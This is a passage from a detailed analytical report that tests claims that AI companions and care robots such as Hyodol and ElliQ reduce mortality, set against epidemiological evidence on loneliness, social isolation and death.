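# AI companions and care robots judged against the evidence on social contact and mortality

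## The question and the terms it uses

A care robot is a physical robot used in the care of older or disabled people. An AI companion is software that people use for company and personal conversation, on a phone, speaker or tabletop device. Governments and some insurers now supply these machines to older people who live alone, often citing health as a reason, because lonely and isolated people die earlier, on average, than others. That does not show that a machine's company will lengthen someone's life. Connecting the two claims requires several bodies of research, including long-term studies of large populations, trials of human visitors and callers, and trials of the machines themselves.

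South Korea supplies these machines on a large scale. Hyodol, made by a startup of the same name, is a soft doll shaped like a seven-year-old child. Local authorities first tried it in 2019, in Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district and the city of Goyang, and by June 2026 it had reached 185 local governments (구, *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, Segye Ilbo, 2026). The company says about 14,500 dolls are in use, including those owned by individuals and those in nursing homes (AFP, *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, Arab News, 2026). The doll uses ChatGPT for open conversation, alongside scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. In one of the earliest scripts, the doll says when its owner comes home, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Sensors in the doll register touch. It also asks daily about mood, pain, meals, medication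 and sleep, and sends the answers to welfare workers if the user consents.

The health claim for Hyodol is mainly about depression. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires that 278 users, with an average age of 81, completed when the doll arrived and about six months later. The number of people scoring 10 or more on a 15-item depression scale, which the team treated as high risk, fell 45%, from 92 to 51. Average loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell from 44.0 to 41.3.

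It is unclear how much of this the doll caused, because the study had no comparison group. The same people began receiving home care visits when the doll arrived, and they also had video counseling. They answered the first questionnaire in winter and the second between July and November. Some high scorers would have scored lower the second time anyway, since people who first answer in a bad week tend to return toward their usual level. The paper's odds ratio of 3.16 implies that about 60 people left the high-risk group and about 19 entered it. Jung and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for controlled trials.

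Arguments for such devices usually cite mortality as a reason to act, not as an outcome the studies measured. Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, followed twelve frequent users of Hyodol, a robot doll, for eight months. Their introduction cites about 871,000 deaths a year linked to social isolation. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), links the same number to loneliness. Lee and colleagues then name social isolation as their main outcome but measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings. The two terms are often swapped like this, so both need defining.

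### Loneliness, isolation and human contact

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Researchers measure it by asking the person. Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with other people, and researchers measure it by recording how many friends and relatives someone sees, how often, and whether they belong to any group. WHO makes much the same distinction, between a painful feeling and an objective lack. In this report, human contact means time spent interacting with other people, in person or remotely. Interacting with a machine doesn't count, because otherwise giving people companion devices to interact with would reduce their isolation by definition. A video call to a daughter through a tabletop device is therefore human contact, but a chat with the device itself is not.

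A person can be isolated or lonely without being both. A retired surveyor who lives alone, talks to a neighbor on Sundays and phones his brother once a month is isolated by any count of social contact. If he wants no more company than he has, he would score very low on a loneliness questionnaire. A widow who lives with her son's family and eats with four people every evening is not isolated, but she is lonely if she has had nobody to talk to about the things that matter to her since her husband died.

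If each of them were given a talking doll, it might ease her loneliness but could do little for his, because he has little. It would not add a person to either household. Something similar may hold for Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user in Yongin whom AFP interviewed. She lives alone, has limited contact with her daughter, and says she prefers the doll to people, who have hurt her. If the doll has eased her distress, her loneliness score would have fallen while her isolation stayed the same or deepened. Whether that should be expected to help her survive depends on whether the harm comes from loneliness or isolation.

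### The machines, and who pays for them

Robot pets imitate animals, and most of them do not converse. Researchers have studied PARO, a robot seal, in many care homes. New York State hands out cheaper robot cats and dogs, which have touch sensors and a simulated heartbeat, and which purr, bark and wag their tails (Newsday, 2023). Some newer models carry AI software. South Jeolla Province in South Korea gave 100 robot dogs to older people living alone in the city of Mokpo, according to *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression* (김, 2026). The province announced in June 2026 that depression among the recipients had dropped by 63%, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Companion Dogs Ease Loneliness*.

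Talking tabletop devices sit in one place and hold spoken conversations. The main American example is ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics. It is shaped like a little desk lamp, and its head has no eyes but can turn and glow. A touch screen stands beside it. It starts conversations, gives reminders, leads exercises and places video calls to relatives. Hyodol and a rival Korean doll, Chorong, have much the same functions in a body made for hugging, so they fall between this group and the robot pets.

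Chatbots have no body. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever it receives, and a chatbot built on one can keep up a conversation on nearly any subject. Some products give the chatbot a name and a personality for companionship, while many people simply talk to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The same models now run inside the other machines, which makes older research harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues note that users of Hyodol's earlier rule-based version commonly complained that it could not sustain a natural dialogue. A trial of that version is only partial evidence about the present doll, which could have better or worse effects.

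In South Korea, a public body usually pays. A second Segye Ilbo article, *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* (구, 2026), reports that 124 local governments use Chorong, and the Mokpo dogs came through a pilot program of the national Ministry of Health and Welfare. For *Can AI robots replace family?*, the Korea Herald met four people who had received robots through local welfare programs, and all four described the robots as "human" or "family."

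Some American states also pay for companion robots. McKnight's Senior Living reported that New York had distributed 31,500 robot pets by 2024 and that more than 30 other states had similar efforts. New York funds the pets from its state budget, recipients pay nothing, and caseworkers choose recipients with a screening test for social isolation, according to Mountain Lake PBS. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to cover the social robot ElliQ under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It covers eligible people in two of the state's long-term care programs, with no cap on numbers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply ElliQ to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI*. In 2023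 a private buyer paid about $250 for the device, plus a subscription.

In the pilot that preceded Washington's decision, 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness. Newsday wrote that users of New York's earlier program experienced "a 95% reduction in loneliness," which describes how much loneliness fell, not how many people felt less lonely. Nearly everyone in a pilot could feel slightly less lonely without loneliness falling by anything close to 95%.

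People mostly get chatbots directly rather than through an agency, and older people are not the main users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same research that 4% used them for companionship. One in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, and the share was lower at older ages, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Only 20% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots even to search for information. But generative AI use among Americans aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, according to surveys by AARP, the American organization for older people, cited in The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026).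 Estimates of companionship use depend on the question asked. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of internet-using American adults made significant emotional or social use of AI companions, far above Pew's figures.

### From early death to longer life

Few suppliers say outright that their device lengthens lives. More often the death figures and the device appear a few lines apart and the reader makes the connection. Spelled out, the connection needs four claims:

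1. Loneliness or isolation causes earlier death, and does not merely accompany it.
2. Someone can change the loneliness or isolation of an older person, and survival improves when they do.
3. The machine in question brings about that change.
4. The machine does not reduce the person's human contact.

The evidence for causation starts with cohort studies, which record how lonely or isolated people are and then track who dies. They report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate at any moment in one group divided by the rate in another. A hazard ratio of 1.32 means a death rate 32% higher. The ratio measures the difference between groups but does not show what caused it. For example, a man with heart failure might stop going out, see fewer people and die sooner. Illnesses like his would produce an association between isolation and death even if isolation were harmless.

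Even if solitude harms people, it might be hard to treat, or treatment might come too late to undo decades of damage. The direct way to find out is a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. A trial of human visitors would give evidence on whether treating solitude can improve survival at all, regardless of whether robots can provide that treatment.

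The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters most for what a machine can change. If the feeling of loneliness causes the harm, a doll could in principle help directly. If the harm comes from having nobody to notice a swollen leg or drive to the clinic, a doll can help only by bringing people in, for instance by prompting a call to a relative. Trials also need to separate the effect of the machine from the effects of attention and novelty. An active control does this by giving the comparison group something else that provides similar attention and novelty, such as a soft toy or a human caller. Because deaths take years to accumulate, trials tend to rely on a surrogate outcome, a quick measure such as a loneliness score that stands in for mortality. A better score predicts longer life only if the first two claims hold for loneliness in particular.

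The last claim is about the people around the user. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, told AFP that she had seen it ease depression markedly, but also that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents. This would be substitution, in which using the machine reduces the human contact a person would otherwise have had. Welfare offices could also visit less. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the dolls as a first line of defense for carers who cannot be with every client, and a carer who can check a client's mood on a screen has one less reason to visit. In supplementation, using the machine leaves human contact unchanged or increases it. New York's aging office told Newsday that ElliQ does this by offering to call family members when a user mentions a problem.

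Even where all four claims hold, a device's effect on mortality is smaller than its effect on loneliness. In an invented example, lonely people die at a rate 20% above everyone else's, and loneliness itself accounts for half of that excess. A device ends loneliness for one in ten of its lonely users, and the risk that loneliness added for them disappears at once. The average death rate among users then falls from 1.20 to 1.19 times that of other people, a reduction of about 0.8%. That might be worth paying for across a whole country, but no ordinary trial would detect it.

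A device could also save lives without relieving anyone's loneliness. Fortune (2023) reported that when a New York user fell at home, her ElliQ responded to her call and phoned her neighbor and then her daughter. The Hyodol doll reminds people to take their medicine. These functions may well matter for survival, but a pill dispenser with an alarm button might provide them just as well. Fewer deaths among owners of a talking doll would therefore not be enough to show that talking with it had helped.

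None of this settles whether the machines are worth having. Kim Young-bun, who is 79 and owns a Hyodol, told AFP that before it came she had no one to talk to all day, and her mouth "almost felt stale from not speaking." If the doll makes her days better, that is a good reason to give her one, even if it doesn't lengthen her life. Public insurers, however, look for better health or savings. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to change its pitch from how ElliQ helps older adults to how it helps a health plan. He defended the cost to Medicaid partly by arguing that more years of independence at home would save the state money.

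## Cohort studies of loneliness, isolation and death

The claim that loneliness or isolation shortens life rests mainly on cohort studies. In dozens of them, isolated people died sooner on average than people with more company. Lonely people also died sooner, but by a smaller margin. Researchers still disagree about whether the feeling or the lack of contact matters more. Older people receiving care at home are probably the closest match to the people now getting companion robots, and among them, the lonely were less likely than the rest to die within a year.

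### From a questionnaire to a hazard ratio

UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited about half a million people between 2006 and 2010, most of them middle-aged. They visited an assessment center and answered a questionnaire. *Social connection and mortality in UK Biobank* (Foster, Gill and colleagues, 2023) used the answers of 458,146 of them. The questions covered how often friends or family visited, whether the person lived alone, whether they joined a weekly group activity, how often they could confide in someone close, and whether they often felt lonely. National registers later supplied the date and cause of each death, so the researchers needed nothing more from the participants. Over a median of 12.6 years, 33,135 people (7.2%) died.

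Among participants who lived alone, 10.5% died, compared with 6.5% of those who lived with someone, a ratio of 1.63. But people living alone also smoked more, lived in poorer areas and had more long-term illnesses, any of which could account for some of the extra deaths.

The usual tool for separating such influences is the Cox proportional hazards model. It treats a person's death rate at any moment as a baseline rate, shared by everyone, multiplied by a fixed number for each of the person's characteristics:

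death rate = baseline rate × (number for living alone) × (number for smoking) × …

To calculate a hazard ratio, researchers compare each person who dies with everyone still alive at that point in the study. The ratio for living alone is above 1 if people who live alone die more often than their smoking, illnesses and other factors in the model would predict. When Foster and colleagues adjusted for smoking, drinking, exercise, weight, neighborhood deprivation, the number of long-term illnesses and the other social measures, the ratio fell from 1.63 to 1.25 for living alone and from 1.18 to 1.06 for often feeling lonely.

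It is hard to know which characteristics a study should adjust for. A widower might drink because he is lonely, in which case adjusting for drinking hides part of the harm that loneliness does him. Failing to adjust for an illness that keeps people at home exaggerates the harm of isolation, because it attributes to isolation deaths that the illness caused. Many characteristics could be both a cause and a result of loneliness or isolation, and a questionnaire filled in once cannot show which came first.

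Foster and colleagues tried to limit the problem by repeating their analyses without anyone who had cardiovascular disease or cancer at the start, and without anyone who died in the first two years. The results were similar, and often stronger, so people who were already dying of those diseases probably do not explain the association. But people with lung disease or early dementia stayed in the sample, and a count of diagnoses is a rough measure of how ill someone is.

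### Pooled results, and the risk to one person

A 2023 meta-analysis combined the results of 90 cohort studies with 2,205,199 adults, giving more weight to the more precise results. Isolated people died at 1.32 times the rate of others, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.26 to 1.39. For lonely people the ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.20. Isolation was also associated with more deaths among people who were already ill, with ratios of 1.28 for those with cardiovascular disease and 1.51 for those with breast cancer.

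The number of extra deaths these ratios imply depends on the baseline death rate. Suppose that 15% of a group of older people with ordinary social lives die within ten years, so that 85% survive. If isolated people have 1.32 times the death rate throughout, 0.85 raised to the power 1.32, or 80.7%, of them survive and about 19.3% die. With a ratio of 1.14, about 16.9% of lonely people die. That is 43 extra deaths over ten years per 1,000 isolated people and 19 per 1,000 lonely people.

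If isolation caused all the extra deaths among isolated people, and a program ended it completely on the first day, the program would prevent one death over ten years for about every 23 isolated people. The equivalent figure for loneliness is about 52. Real programs would achieve less, so a trial that counted deaths would have to be large.

### Fifteen cigarettes a day

People usually hear the claim that loneliness kills as a comparison with smoking. The comparison goes back to *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), a meta-analysis of 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 1.50 times the odds of surviving.

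Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% higher odds of survival don't mean a 50% higher chance of survival. On average, 29% of the people in these studies died. If half had strong relationships and half had weak ones, an odds ratio of 1.50 would mean that about 25% of the first group and 33% of the second died. The weakly connected would be a third more likely to die, and the strongly connected about 12% more likely to survive.

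Medical Xpress' *Relationships improve your odds of survival by 50 percent* (2010), which carried Brigham Young University's announcement of the paper, already described low social interaction as "Equivalent to smoking 15 cigarettes a day." The paper itself had a chart that put its result beside figures for smoking, alcohol, obesity and other risks, all taken from other meta-analyses. Those reviews covered different people and made different comparisons.

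The US Department of Health and Human Services later drew a similar chart, *Lacking social connection is as dangerous as smoking up to 15 cigarettes*, which shows an effect of about 0.64 for lacking social connection and about 0.52 for smoking. The 0.64 is very nearly the natural logarithm of 1.91, and its confidence interval matches too. In the 2010 meta-analysis, 1.91 is the odds ratio for what Holt-Lunstad and colleagues called complex measures of social integration, which combine several facts about a person's life, such as marriage, network size and participation in that network. It was the highest odds ratio among the ten types of measure in the paper. Loneliness had an odds ratio of 1.45, from only eight estimates, which would be 0.37 on the same chart, well below smoking. Living alone had an odds ratio of 1.19, or 0.17 on the chart, with a confidence interval that included the possibility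 of no effect.

The 2010 paper's comparison with smoking was not about loneliness, but *Health Risks of Loneliness*, a page for patients in Wales from Aneurin Bevan University Health Board, cites the paper for the statement that loneliness and living alone are "as bad for your health as smoking 15 cigarettes a day." The page also states that loneliness raises the risk of death by 29%, citing a second meta-analysis that Holt-Lunstad's group published in 2015. In that paper, 29% was the figure for isolation, and the figure for loneliness was 26%. Even an article in The Conversation that called the cigarette analogy arguably sensationalist reported the 2010 result as "lonely people" being 50% more likely to die prematurely.

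Two choices in the 2010 analysis also made its ratios larger. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues compared the highest level of social connection with the lowest when a study reported several levels. They also used the model with the fewest adjustments, for consistency, when a study reported more than one. For measures of networks, marriage and living arrangements, adjusted odds ratios were about 14% smaller than unadjusted ones. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues argue that the true effect could still be larger than their estimate, because crude questions obscure real differences and some adjustments remove part of the effect itself. Both points are fair, but neither justifies the comparison with smoking.

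Batty, Zaninotto and colleagues (2021), in *Are a lack of social relationships and cigarette smoking really equally powerful*, compared loneliness, isolation and smoking directly by measuring all three in the same people. They used data from 466,876 members of UK Biobank and 7,505 members of the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. They ranked everyone from least to most lonely, least to most isolated and lightest to heaviest smoker, then estimated the difference in death rates between the two ends of each ranking, adjusting for age and sex. Smoking predicted death most strongly in both cohorts, followed by isolation and then loneliness. Isolation came close to smoking only for deaths from cardiovascular disease.

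Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also excluded studies in which the support came from something other than a person, such as a pet. Their figures therefore concern human relationships only. A supplier who quotes them to promote a robot cat is using figures that exclude pets, the product's nearest equivalent.

### Newer studies that disagree

The pooled ratios suggest that isolation is more dangerous than loneliness. Yoneda, Jackson and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm this in *Is My Loneliness Killing Me?*, but found that loneliness had a slightly stronger association with death. They ran the same models in 11 long-running studies with 175,070 people from 18 countries, 32,239 of whom died. A journal had accepted their plan before they saw the data, which left them little room to choose a method that suited a conclusion. They converted every questionnaire to a scale from 0 to 10. Each additional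 point of loneliness was associated with a death rate 1.05 times as high, and each point of isolation with a rate 1.04 times as high. With both in the same model, the ratio for loneliness stayed at 1.05 and the ratio for isolation fell to 1.03.

Yoneda and colleagues conclude that loneliness is a more robust predictor than isolation. For death, the difference is mostly in consistency across studies. Loneliness had a statistically clear association with death in ten of the eleven studies and isolation in seven, but the pooled confidence intervals overlap. The difference is much clearer for severe cognitive impairment. Each additional point of loneliness was associated with a ratio of 1.08, while isolation had no clear association after adjusting for loneliness.

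A second new study, *Loneliness and social isolation in transitions to adverse health conditions and mortality* (2026), measured the risk of falling ill separately from the risk of dying. It followed 236,879 UK Biobank members until 2022 and recorded when they developed cancer, a circulatory disease, or a hormonal or metabolic disease such as diabetes. Lonely people developed circulatory and hormonal or metabolic diseases at 1.12 to 1.17 times the rate of others, and isolated people at 1.05 to 1.08 times. After a diagnosis, however, isolated patients died at 1.28 to 1.42 times the rate of others, depending on the disease, and lonely patients at 1.05 to 1.13 times.

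*Cross-National Evidence on Risk of Death Associated with Loneliness* (Egbujie, Betini and colleagues, 2025) covered 383,386 people aged 65 and over who were receiving home care in Canada, Finland and New Zealand. Between 16% and 24% were lonely, depending on the country. After adjustment for health, lonely people were less likely to die within a year than those who were not lonely, with hazard ratios of 0.82 in Canada, 0.85 in Finland and 0.77 in New Zealand. All three confidence intervals were well below 1. Egbujie said the finding contradicts much of the research on the general population (Fortune, 2025).

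### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. The hazard ratio of 1.05 is for a single point on a ten-point loneliness scale, while the ratio of 1.14 compares lonely people with everyone else. Ratios per point multiply, so someone four points lonelier than a neighbor would have a death rate 1.05⁴ = 1.22 times as high. A gap of less than three points is enough to reach 1.14.

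The common scale also makes it hard to compare loneliness with isolation. In a cohort that scored isolation from zero to four, one more missing type of contact, such as never seeing friends, moves a person two and a half points on the common scale and gives a ratio of about 1.10. Nobody knows how much loneliness is equivalent to that. Yoneda and colleagues also found 20 different definitions of isolation in 32 earlier publications that used the same English cohort.

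Yoneda and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, and then for symptoms of depression, but not for physical disease. Sick people tend to be lonelier, so illness probably caused some of the deaths that the study attributed to loneliness. Foster and colleagues, who adjusted for the number of long-term illnesses, found a mortality ratio of only 1.06 between people who often felt lonely and people who did not.

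The new studies also looked at people at different stages of decline, which may best explain why their results differ. Yoneda and colleagues used a second set of models to follow people as their thinking deteriorated. Each point of loneliness was associated with a 10% higher death rate among people with no cognitive impairment and a 2% higher rate among the severely impaired, with no clear association among the mildly impaired. Among UK Biobank members, loneliness similarly predicted becoming ill better than it predicted dying afterward. Home care clients are mostly ill already, so if loneliness predicts death mainly among people who are still well, studies of these clients should find a weak association or none.

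The findings on isolation are less consistent. In UK Biobank, isolation strongly predicted death after a diagnosis, but Yoneda and colleagues found a clear association only among people without cognitive impairment. A patient recovering from a heart attack and a person with advanced dementia may need different things from other people. The two studies also measured isolation differently.

The studies also differ in length of follow-up. People who die within a year of an assessment mostly die of something they already had. If loneliness damages health slowly, over a decade or two, a one-year study would miss the effect. The studies that Yoneda and colleagues used ran for up to 26 years.

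None of this explains a ratio below 1. Egbujie and colleagues suggest that loneliness may result from changes in health rather than cause them. That is plausible, but if failing health made people lonely, lonely people would normally be more likely to die, so some other factor must be lowering the ratio.

One possible explanation is that some people are too ill to report being lonely. In an invented example, an agency cares for 1,000 people. A hundred are so ill or confused that they cannot describe their feelings, so the assessor does not record them as lonely, and 60 of them die within the year. Of the other 900, 180 say they are lonely, and 20% die whether they are lonely or not. The death rate is then 20% among people recorded as lonely and 25% (204 out of 820) among everyone else. The ratio of 0.80 is close to what Egbujie and colleagues found, although loneliness has no effect on anyone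 in the example. Adjusting for health should remove some of this distortion, but only as far as the assessment records how close to death each person is.

The way people enter home care could have the same effect. A man whose wife cooks and helps him wash may not apply until he is very ill, whereas a man with nobody may need help much sooner. Lonely clients would then be healthier than the rest in ways that a list of diagnoses does not show. People who are visibly dying may also have their families around them. None of these explanations implies that loneliness protects anyone.

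### Which kinds of contact carry the association

A single isolation score can hide large differences between its parts, so Foster and colleagues estimated a separate ratio for each of their five questions, adjusting for the other four.

| Answer at the start of the study | People | Died | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends or family never visit | 7,554 | 14.0% | 1.39 |
| They visit about once every three months | 30,026 | 7.7% | 1.11 |
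| They visit about once a month | 61,384 | 6.6% | 1.02 |
| Lives alone | 84,472 | 10.5% | 1.25 |
| No weekly group activity | 137,801 | 8.0% | 1.13 |
| Never able to confide in someone close | 66,638 | 9.8% | 1.07 |
| Often feels lonely | 83,915 | 8.3% | 1.06 |

The ratios for visits compare each group with people who had visitors daily. The death rate was no lower with daily visits than with monthly ones. It rose only when visits were less frequent than monthly, and it rose most among people who had no visitors. Foster and colleagues point out that if the relationship is causal, a small change could do a lot of good for someone who sees nobody. Causation is far from certain, because people with no visitors are unusual (fewer than 2% of the sample) and could differ from others in ways that no questionnaire recorded.

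Living alone and having no visitors were worse together than separately. Compared with people who lived with someone and had daily visitors, the ratio was 1.19 for those who lived alone but had daily visitors, 1.33 for those who lived with someone but had no visitors, and 1.77 for those who lived alone and had no visitors. Joining a weekly group did not seem to help people in this last category. Foster and colleagues suggest that visits may bring more practical help than a group does, and a better chance that someone notices declining health.

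The ranking may be wrong because the paper does not list age among the factors in its models. Participants who lived alone were 57.8 years old on average and lonely participants were 55.5, compared with 56.5 for the whole sample. Death rates at these ages rise by roughly a tenth with each additional year, so models that left out age would overstate the danger of living alone and understate that of loneliness. They would probably not inflate the figure for visits, because people with infrequent visitors were also younger than average.

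Batty and colleagues, who adjusted for age, also found that isolation predicted death more strongly than loneliness did in UK Biobank. *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions*, an analysis of 489,741 UK Biobank members, gives a ratio of 1.28 for isolation and death. Of its three questions about isolation, the one on living alone was the most predictive. Isolation was not associated with most of the 59 conditions, which fits the finding that isolated people are not much more likely to get ill but do worse once they are.

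All of these analyses draw on the same volunteers, so they do not independently confirm one another. Only 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part. Their better health may have pulled the ratios toward 1, according to *Evaluation of Changes in Social Isolation and Loneliness with Incident Cardiovascular Events*. The paper also warns that UK Biobank's short question sets may understate how isolated or lonely people were, although earlier studies using those questions found risks comparable to those from validated scales. Foster and colleagues add that a yes-or-no question, such as theirs about often feeling lonely, cannot capture severity.

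### What the ratios imply for machines

If feeling lonely itself shortens lives, a machine that relieves loneliness could help, but the gain would be small. Jung and colleagues found that average loneliness among Hyodol users fell by 2.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, which is a little under half a point on the ten-point scale that Yoneda and colleagues used. At 5% per point, the death rate would fall by about 2%. In a group where 15% would otherwise die within ten years, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 people. Even this small gain assumes that the doll caused the whole improvement, that the improvement lasts for ten years, and that loneliness causes all the extra deaths associated with it.

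If contact is what matters, the prospects for a machine are worse. The questions with the highest ratios in UK Biobank concern visits from other people and living with them, neither of which a doll or chatbot provides. An AI companion most obviously offers a way to confide and some relief from loneliness, but those had the two lowest ratios. A device could still help by prompting calls and visits, but it could also do harm by replacing them. Suppose a man's only visitor is his daughter, who comes once a month, and she stops coming because the doll seems to be keeping him happy. If the ratios were entirely causal, a ten-year risk of death of 15% would rise to almost 20%. That increase is more than twice the reduction he could gain from a complete cure for loneliness at the pooled ratio of 1.14.

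Loneliness and isolation may also matter little themselves, if poor health and poverty both leave people alone and kill them early. Better company, whether from a neighbor or a robot, would then do little to lengthen anyone's life, and the case for a companion would have to rest on quality of life. Egbujie and colleagues similarly argue that health systems should treat loneliness as a mental health priority whatever its relationship with physical health.

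A supplier cannot simply apply the general-population ratio of 1.14 to the people who receive these machines. Hyodol users in the study by Jung and colleagues were 81 on average, while UK Biobank members were 56 or 57 when they answered their questionnaires. Washington State pays for ElliQ for people in long-term care programs. Home care clients are a better match, and among them loneliness was associated with fewer deaths in the following year, probably for reasons other than the effects of loneliness. Larger cohorts cannot settle whether loneliness, isolation or something underlying both is responsible. That requires comparisons in which background and health differ less, such as those between siblings or between people with different inherited genes.

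## Genetic and sibling studies, and how contact could affect survival

Sibling comparisons suggest that family background does not explain why lonely and isolated people die earlier. Genetic studies support the idea that loneliness causes depression, but the one genetic estimate for death is too imprecise to show whether loneliness also affects survival. Neither method shows how company would keep someone alive, which matters because machines could provide only some of what company does.

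### Confounding and reverse causation

Confounding occurs when something else causes both loneliness and early death. A boy with a violent father might grow up distrusting people and start smoking at fourteen. At sixty he is lonely and has lung disease, but his loneliness did not damage his lungs. Adjusting for such factors removes some of this distortion. In *Social Isolation and Mortality in Older Adults in Sweden*, isolated people died at 1.33 times the rate of others after adjustment for age and sex. The ratio fell to 1.25 when the model also included smoking, drinking and exercise, and to 1.17 in the last of five models. It could fall further if the models included factors that nobody recorded.

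An unrecorded factor would not have to be very strong to explain why lonely people develop more cardiovascular disease. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and cardiovascular disease incidence*, found that lonely older Americans developed heart disease or stroke at 1.15 times the rate of others. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole difference if it was associated with both loneliness and cardiovascular disease by a ratio of 1.44 each.

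In reverse causation, illness leads to loneliness. For example, a woman with arthritic knees may become lonely after giving up her choir because the hall is up two flights of stairs. *Bidirectional associations between loneliness and physical multimorbidity* (2026) tested both directions in five cohorts from 19 countries. People with multimorbidity, meaning several long-term illnesses at once, became lonely at 1.25 times the rate of others, and lonely people developed multimorbidity at 1.10 times the rate of others. Social inactivity explained part of the link from multimorbidity to loneliness.

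### Comparing brothers and sisters

Full siblings usually grow up in the same household and share about half of their genetic variation. If a poor childhood explained the extra deaths among lonely people, lonely women would live as long, on average, as their sisters who are not lonely.

Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, made this comparison among siblings who had both joined UK Biobank. They split each person's loneliness into two parts, the family's average and the person's distance from it:

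log death rate = *a* × (family average) + *b* × (own answer − family average) + other factors

Suppose one of two sisters is often lonely (scored 1) and the other is not (0). The family average is 0.5, so one sister is half a point above it and the other half a point below. The number *b* measures how much more often the lonely sibling dies, and it gives the within-family hazard ratio. Families where everyone gave the same answer add nothing to *b*, because no one differs from the family average. About 19% of participants were often lonely, so fewer than a third of sibling pairs would differ. The result is less precise than an ordinary comparison because few participants had a sibling in the study and most sibling pairs would give the same answer.

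Sibling comparisons control only for what siblings share, which includes family background and some of the genetic confounding, so they don't rule out reverse causation. For example, if one sister develops multiple sclerosis at forty, and the disease first keeps her at home and later kills her, comparing her with her healthy sister makes isolation look like the cause of her death.

### Mendelian randomization

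Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so chance determines which children inherit a variant that makes people slightly more prone to loneliness. Illness later in life, such as arthritis at seventy, cannot change which variants a person carries. If loneliness shortens life, people who carry more of these variants should die slightly earlier.

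The basic estimate is a ratio:

effect of loneliness on death = (effect of the variants on death) ÷ (effect of the variants on loneliness)

Genetic variants with a weak effect on loneliness magnify any error in the estimate for death. Suppose a set of variants raises the chance of being lonely by 2 percentage points, and carriers die at 1.005 times the rate of other people. To estimate the hazard ratio for loneliness, researchers divide the logarithm of 1.005 by 0.02, which is the same as raising 1.005 to the 50th power and gives 1.28. If the confidence interval for carriers runs from 0.96 to 1.05, which most researchers would consider precise, the interval for loneliness runs from 0.13 to 11.5.

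The ratio measures a causal effect only under three assumptions:

1. The variants are reliably associated with loneliness.
2. Nothing else influences both who carries the variants and who dies.
3. The variants affect death only through loneliness.

These assumptions are easier to defend for something like a substance in the blood, which a gene may control fairly directly. No gene controls loneliness that directly. The relevant variants probably act through temperament, mood and many other traits, each of which could affect health separately. For example, a variant that makes people anxious might lead them to avoid parties and also to smoke. The calculation would then count the harm from smoking as an effect of loneliness, which violates the third assumption. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy.

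The second assumption may fail because parents influence their children through both genes and upbringing. A withdrawn mother, for example, may pass on variants linked to withdrawal and also raise her children in a quiet house with few visitors. Comparing the genes of siblings would separate the two influences, but Hilliard and colleagues judged that UK Biobank has too few siblings for that. They also found signs that some of their variants were weak, which casts doubt on the first assumption. They checked their results with several methods that tolerate some invalid variants, but no check can fully exclude pleiotropy.

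Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of a lifelong tendency to loneliness, and relieving an 81-year-old's loneliness for the rest of her life is a much smaller change.

### The results for death and disease

Nesta, a British innovation agency that worked on the study with several universities, published the detailed figures. The isolation score in Nesta's tables combines household size with the frequency of visits and runs from 0 to 2, so each of its ratios is for a one-point difference. The other rows compare people who often felt lonely with those who did not.

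| Outcome | Ordinary comparison | Within families | Genetic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, by loneliness | 1.34 (1.30–1.39) | 1.25 (1.07–1.46) | 1.26 (0.16–9.79) |
| Death, by isolation | 1.34 (1.29–1.40) | 1.67 (1.34–2.08) | 9.90 (0.31–314.75) |
| Depression diagnosis, by loneliness | 2.54 (2.44–2.63) | 2.25 (1.89–2.67) | 2.13 (1.42–3.20) |
| Coronary artery disease, by loneliness | 1.10 (1.02–1.19) | 1.27 (0.92–1.75) | 1.15 (0.92–1.44) |
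| Heart failure, by loneliness | 1.29 (1.12–1.50) | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 0.95 (0.73–1.24) |
| Stroke, by loneliness | 1.11 (0.92–1.33) | 1.28 (0.94–1.73) | 0.90 (0.61–1.31) |

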